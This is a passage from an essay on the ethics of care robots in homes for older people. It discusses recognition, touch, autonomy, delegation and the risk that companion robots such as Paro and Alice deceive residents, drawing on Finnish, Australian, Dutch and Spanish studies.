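Kreitmair's stricter standard requires a recogniser to act voluntarily, be capable of consciousness, and stand in a mutual relationship with the other person. Chatbots meet none of these conditions, and Kreitmair doubts that they could provide recognition even in Laitinen's broad sense. But because the strict standard requires mutuality, it may also exclude patients with advanced dementia, and Kreitmair accepts that the argument does not settle whether "empathic" machines are acceptable in their care. Care homes most often buy robot seals for these patients.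 The broad conception is more useful here because it implies that they can receive recognition and can therefore miss out on it.

In *Robots and Human Sociality*, Laitinen (2016) proposes that robots can be something between a recogniser and a mere thing. He says they are not recognisers themselves but can send "real recognitive messages", and that their feedback combines objective, non-social information with simulated recognition. Similarly, the paper of a thank-you letter feels no gratitude, but the gratitude is real because somebody wrote the letter. A physiotherapist could likewise record praise for a robot to play when a resident finishes her exercises.

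If software composes the praise, nobody had her in mind, so the comparison with a letter fails. The praise still has an objective basis, because she did walk forty metres and the machine can report this as accurately as a nurse could. That may help her self-esteem, which depends partly on what she has achieved. But because a machine can't pass on concern that nobody feels, the praise does less for her need to matter to someone as an irreplaceable individual.

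The philosopher Ingar Brinck and the cognitive scientist Christian Balkenius go further in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), arguing that robots can take part in mutual recognition if we understand it in a "deflationary" way, as something that bodies do when they meet. First, each party identifies the other from movement, gaze and voice, and forms expectations. Each then confirms this, perhaps with a greeting or a slight change of movement. Recognition becomes mutual when one shows that the other can influence its behaviour, and taking turns keeps it going. Brinck and Balkenius say today's robots could do all of this, although they know of none that fully meets the requirements.

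Brinck and Balkenius treat human and robot as equals only in a functional sense, for a particular task, and do not claim that a robot is a person's moral equal. They also share some of the Finnish authors' worries, and use Honneth's theory to criticise robots whose design plays on users' emotions. *Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics* is more sceptical about the whole project. According to this paper, the main accounts of mutual understanding are either implausibly reductive or so demanding that robots may be unable to satisfy them.

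Deflationary recognition would still be valuable to a resident whom a robot lifts out of bed. A robot that waited for her to look at it and adjusted to her movements as she pushed herself up would treat her as taking part in the lift rather than as a load. But it would recognise her only as a partner in lifting, and would respond in the same way to anyone else who moved as she did. Brinck and Balkenius have described a way to make robots less objectifying, but it would not enable robots to care about people.

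### Nurses at a distance and the loss of touch

In teleoperated care, someone can clearly recognise the resident, because a nurse operates the robot. Laitinen and colleagues cite a 2015 pilot study by Vermeersch, Sampsel and Kleman, in which a nurse carried out health checks on older adults through a telepresence robot with a stethoscope. The older adults accepted the robot readily and felt "as if the nurse was present". However, the robot was hard to use, and the nurses, who use their hands to examine patients, were frustrated that they could not touch or palpate them.

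Touch does more than gather information. Parviainen, Turja and Van Aerschot (2018), in *Robots and Human Touch in Care*, note that a nurse who lifts or feeds someone can comfort her with the same movement, and can sense how she responds. In autumn 2016 they surveyed 3,800 Finnish care workers, mostly practical and registered nurses, who rated possible uses of robots from 1 to 10. The average scores for four kinds of help were:

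| Help for an older person | Autonomous robot | Teleoperated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bathing and dressing | 3.85 | 4.41 |
| Using the toilet | 3.93 | 4.57 |
| Physiotherapy | 4.59 | 5.19 |
| Moving about the home | 5.40 | 6.24 |

Putting a human in control raised every score, but by less than one point. The task made more difference. For both kinds of robot, help with moving about scored at least one and a half points higher than help with bathing. If care workers had objected only to the absence of a person, teleoperation should have reassured them more. Parviainen and colleagues think care workers want to keep robots out of the most intimate tasks, where touch matters most. Doubts about safety could also explain part of the pattern.

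These are staff views about imagined robots, and the people whom staff wash may disagree. In the Hong Kong survey by Lee and colleagues, older people who depended on help tended to prefer a robot for bathing. Staff do not welcome all touch either, and they saw some use for robots in protecting them from threatening patients.

A machine's touch can also affect people. In a 2017 experiment by Shiomi and colleagues, people hugged by a large teddy-bear robot told it more about their personal lives and stayed with it longer than people who were not hugged. But for someone with severe dementia, touch may be the best remaining way to communicate, and communicating requires someone who understands her. Laitinen and colleagues cite 1982 research by Langland and Panicucci, who held that older people receive less touch the more confused they are. If robots take over washing and dressing, residents with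 the most advanced dementia could lose more than other residents.

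## Agency, usefulness and being treated as an individual

A resident who can no longer wash or dress herself may still decide when to get up and what to wear. The philosopher George Agich distinguishes independence from autonomy. An independent person makes her own decisions and carries them out herself, while an autonomous person makes her own decisions but may carry them out with other people's help. Nearly everyone in a care home has lost some independence. If autonomy is separate from independence, residents can keep much of it, and a robot might provide some of the help they need.

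### Handing over the doing

Laitinen and colleagues argue that residents could in principle delegate activities to a robot just as they already delegate them to people, unless something about the task makes it unfit for a robot. In Pirhonen's fieldwork, many residents had left their finances to their children. A woman who could not move about by herself kept her closets in order by telling a visiting friend where everything should go. A man did not care which medicines he took, because he thought the doctor was better able to decide. Another woman had let her son find her a sheltered home. According to Laitinen and colleagues, these people kept the decision and delegated only the activity.

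The closets fit this description. A robot could follow the woman's instructions as the friend did, although the friend presumably came for more than the closets. But the man with the medicines handed over the decision itself and kept only the choice of who would make it, which takes trust in someone's judgement. In *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, Kropf (2025) writes that when relatives decide for someone with dementia, such trust involves their knowing her values, acting on those and not on their own interests, and being able to give reasons for their choices. The son who picked the sheltered home could meet these conditions. The argument from delegation therefore supports giving robots tasks but does little to support letting them make decisions for people.

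Walking aids are the easiest case. Residents told Pirhonen that an ordinary walker let them get to the bathroom without help from staff. LEA (Lean Empowering Assistance), a robotic walking frame, also actively supports the user's walking, drives itself to her, detects obstacles, and provides exercises and reminders. In Agich's terms, it restores some independence as well as protecting autonomy.

Not having to ask other people for help is a benefit in itself. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, a majority of participants (seven) expected a robot to make them freer because they would not have to wait for assistants, nurses or family. One of them found it tiring to have helpers in the house all the time and felt obliged to be cheerful with them, as if at work. Older people often dread being a burden, and Laitinen and colleagues point out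 that a robot does not get annoyed by constant requests.

They also say that devices can take control away from users by being too hard to use or too focused on safety. Suppose a frame like LEA locked its wheels at the garden door because the path was icy. The user could still walk, but she could no longer decide where to go. Laitinen and Pirhonen discuss a similar case, in which a resident refuses her pills for a mistaken reason. Staff may try to persuade her, but if she is competent to weigh the matter, she has a right to make her own mistakes. By the same reasoning, the frame should warn the user about the ice and then let her through. For someone whose judgement is failing, Laitinen and colleagues recommend "assisted self-determination", which shrinks gradually as her capacities do, so that she does not lose every right at the first sign of decline.

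### Where residents get their sense of autonomy

People can also feel more or less in charge of their lives than they are. Pirhonen, Melkas and colleagues (2019), in *Could robots strengthen the sense of autonomy of older people*, a group that includes Laitinen, study this feeling. In 2013 and 2014 Pirhonen spent 165 hours over two months in an assisted living facility in southern Finland, where 114 residents lived in eight group homes. He socialised with them, took them outside and helped them eat, as a volunteer would. He then interviewed ten of them. The group distinguishes three sources of the residents' sense of autonomy:

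| Source | How it works | Example from the facility | What robots might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Help from friends and relatives makes residents feel less dependent on staff | Visitors bring magazines and cigarettes, and take residents for walks | Video calls through a telepresence robot, or aids that get people out to meet others |
| Coping | Residents use aids, choose easier activities, lower their standards or compare themselves with frailer neighbours | Leo, who was short of breath, sat on a bench instead of going for walks | A robotic wheelchair for going outdoors |
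| Potential | Residents think of what they could still do | Anna praised a beautiful balcony she had not yet visited | Reason to hope that such plans remain possible |

The last column is speculation, as Pirhonen and colleagues acknowledge. The facility had no care robots, and the interviewer did not ask about them. Staff chose ten interviewees they judged fit enough to take part, whereas most residents had some degree of cognitive disorder. The study provides evidence about how fairly alert residents keep up a sense of autonomy, but not about whether robots would help.

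Some of Pirhonen and colleagues' cases count against using robots. Helena, who could not move her legs, said that she got around the facility freely in her wheelchair, but she could get from the dining room only as far as her own door, which a nurse had to open. They imagine a robot that would take her further and get her inside, but an automatic door would solve much of the problem. Hanna had a mobile phone for calling her son but had not called him in the eight months she had lived there, so something other than a lack of technology was stopping her. A robot that offered to place the call every morning might even do harm, because it would be hard for her to keep thinking of the call as something she just hadn't done yet.

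Pirhonen and colleagues consider the worry that such talk is self-deception. They reply that a person's autonomy can decline without any loss of dignity, so residents have less reason to pretend. The distinction between the dignity nobody can lose and its varying realisation has a practical use here. A resident who accepts it can admit, without thinking less of herself, that she will never go out on the balcony.

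### Who gives the robot its instructions

In *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*, Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues interviewed 16 people about robots. The participants were aged 65 to 89 and lived alone in an Australian city, and they watched videos, each about a minute long, of three machines. ElliQ is a talking assistant that makes suggestions and gives reminders without being asked. Vector is a small toylike vehicle, and Biscuit is a furry robot dog.

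Control mattered a great deal to participants. Several thought ElliQ would nag them or run their lives, and one said she might take an axe to it. Some preferred Biscuit because they would be in charge. Others did their own chores and errands partly to stay active, and feared that delegating them to a machine would make them lazy or dull their minds. One woman imagined a visitor finding her talking to a robot and deciding that she could no longer live alone. Yet some liked the idea of help and company. One participant said she would buy an assistant like ElliQ but wasn't ready to hand control over to it.

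The interviewees were reacting to flattering videos, two of them styled as advertisements, and lived largely independently. Care-home residents might welcome more help. But the interviews expose a gap in the argument from delegation. The woman with the closets directed the work herself, whereas ElliQ gives reminders without being asked, more like a relative who rearranges the closets uninvited. Coghlan and colleagues suggest that a device might remind people about medicine only when they have forgotten it.

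An American survey supports the same conclusion. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to rate how much in control they would feel with a household robot under four arrangements: the robot acted on its own, followed what the user had taught it, was remotely controlled by the user, or was remotely controlled by a hired operator. A third party's involvement in programming or operating the robot lowered ratings by about two points on a five-point scale, while the robot's autonomy lowered them by about 0.9. The participants were all between 18 and 34 and were imagining the robots, so the results are weak evidence about older people. Still, a manufacturer or the staff would normally set up a care-home robot, and this kind of third-party involvement lowered the participants' ratings most.

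A robot can require a lot of work from other people, as it did in a nursing home near Barcelona. In spring 2023 the home installed Temi, a talking, wheeled robot with a touchscreen, in the dining hall of its more independent residents. Thirty women took part. Two engineers spent most of an afternoon mapping the hall, and afterwards the tables and chairs had to stay where they were. A caregiver wrote lines for the robot from a distance, dealt with its frequent faults and rephrased the residents' questions so that it could respond. One morning she left it to run by itself. Within minutes it was following someone around and ignoring commands, and a colleague radioed her to come and switch it off. By the end of the first seven weeks it mostly stood unused at the back of the room.

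This was one robot in one home, and a walking frame needs much less attention. But a resident who delegated a task to Temi would really have been delegating it to the caregiver behind the robot, and waiting until that caregiver was free. *Living with a robot at home* also concludes that assistive robots depend on the people and institutions around them, and that older people may lose the benefit when resources run short.

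### Helping a robot

Agency also includes doing things for others. Residents may lose the chance to contribute when everyone around them is there to help them. Laitinen and colleagues are therefore interested in Alice, a robot that looks like a young girl and asks older people for help with tasks such as opening a window. They call the design perceptive, but wonder in what sense the person has really helped, and prefer that people and robots work together to encourage residents to be active.

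The florist's plants needed water, and people who could see the difference were grateful to her. Opening a window for Alice is different, because a robot does not need fresh air. If Alice then thanks the woman who opened it, the thanks are empty, both because the woman has done the robot no good and because it feels no gratitude. She may have enjoyed the task and got some exercise, but those are reasons to be glad she did it rather than to esteem her for it.

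Helping a machine can deserve esteem when a person ultimately benefits. A resident who frees a stuck robot carrying her neighbours' lunch has helped her neighbours. Laitinen and colleagues suggest that older people could train robots, since they know best how people solve the problems of old age. This would help everyone the robots later served. Laitinen and colleagues also note that someone who can use a robot to help herself can use it to help others. A woman in a wheelchair might send one to fetch a neighbour's newspaper, and the neighbour could thank her.

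Alice itself has prompted a useful act of this kind. *Robots Humanize Care*, by van Kemenade, Konijn and Hoorn, describes film of the robot's visits to several healthy older women who lived alone. Alice asked one of them whether she had written back to a friend. She admitted she had not, and began the letter at once. Nobody had to invent a need, and the friend would benefit from the letter whatever one thinks of the robot.

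Care homes also have plenty of real work to share, and Laitinen and Pirhonen urge them to let residents take part as far as they can. They add that retired people have earned a rest. This matters because a home that praised only its useful residents would make the others feel like the burden they fear being. Laitinen and colleagues object to the word "burden", partly because many people enjoy caring for others.

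### Being heard

When an older person goes on an errand with an escort, people often speak to the escort instead of to her. Laitinen and colleagues treat this as a case of what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice, in which prejudice about a group affects who is listened to. They wonder whether people would address the older person if a robot accompanied her. People might, but if the robot could talk, they might speak to it instead.

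The same risk applies to a device they mention for people with Parkinson's disease, whose faces may no longer show what they feel. The device is meant to report patients' emotions to caregivers. It could correct a false impression that a patient is indifferent, but it could also give a hurried nurse a reason to watch the device instead of asking the patient.

Much of the conversation in care homes has little to do with exchanging information. Laitinen and Pirhonen watched four women with cognitive disabilities chatting around a table. The women took turns and nodded at each other, and they plainly enjoyed it, although each was talking about something different. The robot Temi was poorly suited to this kind of conversation. It could give reminders, news and the weather, but it nearly always failed to answer when residents asked when they could go home or whether it knew that they cared about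 it.

Laitinen and colleagues also want residents to have a say in whether their home uses robots. They quote the philosopher Rainer Forst, who says we violate people's dignity if we treat them as though they do not count when we justify the arrangements they live under. Laitinen and Pirhonen propose a council of residents, perhaps with relatives, to look after residents' interests in how the home is run.

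The Barcelona home gave residents some choice. Care workers explained the project beforehand and answered questions, and each woman was free to ignore the robot. But the home's professionals chose which residents would take part and decided to put the robot in the room where residents ate and spent their free time. Being free to ignore a robot gives residents much less control than deciding whether it should be in their dining room. Asking for their opinions is not enough either. When an ethnographer who had spent six weeks there requested interviews, residents said that the robot had nothing to do with them, or that they were afraid of saying something ignorant. Two eventually agreed. A residents' council would have to overcome the same reluctance, probably by asking about the dining room and the daily routine before asking about robots.

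### Being known

Laitinen and Pirhonen describe a resident who could not communicate with the nurses. Her daughter had explained many times that her mother drank only from a glass, because she wanted to see her drink properly. Staff changed often and passed on information badly, so she usually got the standard red plastic mug and left the drink untouched. The 2019 article uses a similar resident, Ella, to argue for robots. A robot could remember her preference for a glass long after she had forgotten it, and remind every new nurse. It would also have no favourites, whereas staff sometimes keep their distance from unpleasant residents.

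The robot would do Ella a real service, but that doesn't settle whether it would recognise her. Storing the word "glass" next to her name is not enough, since a label on the cupboard does the same. Understanding why she wants a glass is more impressive, because someone who knows the reason can see that a clear plastic beaker would do if glass became dangerous. Current language models could probably work that out too, so the difference between the robot and a good nurse need not lie in intelligence.

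The fact was worth recording because it mattered to the daughter that her mother could see what she was drinking, which is why she repeated herself. A robot that passes this on conveys the daughter's concern to a nurse who has never met her, much as a letter would, and the nurse can then treat the resident as the particular person she is. If the robot fetches the glass itself, the resident gets her drink the way she likes it, which realises her dignity more fully than the red mug did. But if no relative or nurse takes any further interest in her, she is left with only an accurate record of her preferences.

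Keeping a file of a person's preferences carries risks. Pirhonen and colleagues warn that people with dementia may not understand that a robot is collecting information about them. Preferences can also change, so someone needs to keep checking the file with the person or with people who know them.

### Attachment and pretence

Van Kemenade and colleagues report that the women who met Alice grew fond of it and treated it like a grandchild. One showed it photographs of a son who lived abroad. They sang together, and the newspaper was read aloud. The researchers also report that the women became less aware that they were talking to a robot, and that none raised a moral concern, even when asked.

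Laitinen and colleagues are concerned that the person may partly experience a one-way attachment as mutual, which can be a form of deception with painful consequences. The film does not settle the matter, because it shows only a few women with a robot that the authors' own laboratory was developing, and it cannot show how they would feel once the visits stopped. But it does suggest that the women remembered Alice was a robot. One who was fond of Alice and wanted to offer it a cookie remarked that it couldn't eat one.

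People with dementia may well be fooled by Paro, the robotic seal. Caregivers in Finnish nursing homes valued it because residents enjoyed it and wanted to look after it, which let them give care instead of only receiving it. The caregivers did not mind whether a resident took it for a robot, a seal or a baby, and their training encourages them to accept a resident's own perception. They also thought that dementia prevented residents from forming long-term attachments to it. Van Kemenade and colleagues found a similar attitude in focus groups with 43 Dutch caregivers, who discussed whether companion robots deceive people with Alzheimer's disease but concluded that the comfort mattered more than any deception.

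The point about memory reasonably answers the fear that residents will suffer when the seal goes away, but it doesn't answer the charge of deception, since a resident can be mistaken afresh every afternoon. The appeal to training is also incomplete, because handing a woman a machine built to seem alive is different from declining to correct her belief that her doll is a baby. A better defence is that the mistake has few consequences. Pirhonen and colleagues argue that deception undermines autonomy when it manipulates someone into a decision, and a resident stroking a seal is not being manipulated into one. The defence would fail if staff used the seal to get her to take her pills.

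For people without dementia, the problem with companion robots may be having to pretend rather than being deceived. None of the 16 Australians complained that a robot would trick them into thinking it had feelings, but some were offended at having to act as if it did. They found this false and patronising, and one woman was visibly furious on behalf of older people in general. Some researchers recommend that users knowingly play along with the fiction, which is what these participants found undignified. Other participants were charmed by Biscuit and saw affection, even compassion, in its behaviour. The caregivers' defence of Paro does not answer the objection, because it concerns residents who may believe the seal is alive. In a home where people with and without dementia share a living room, staff may comfort one resident with the seal and insult another by offering it to her.
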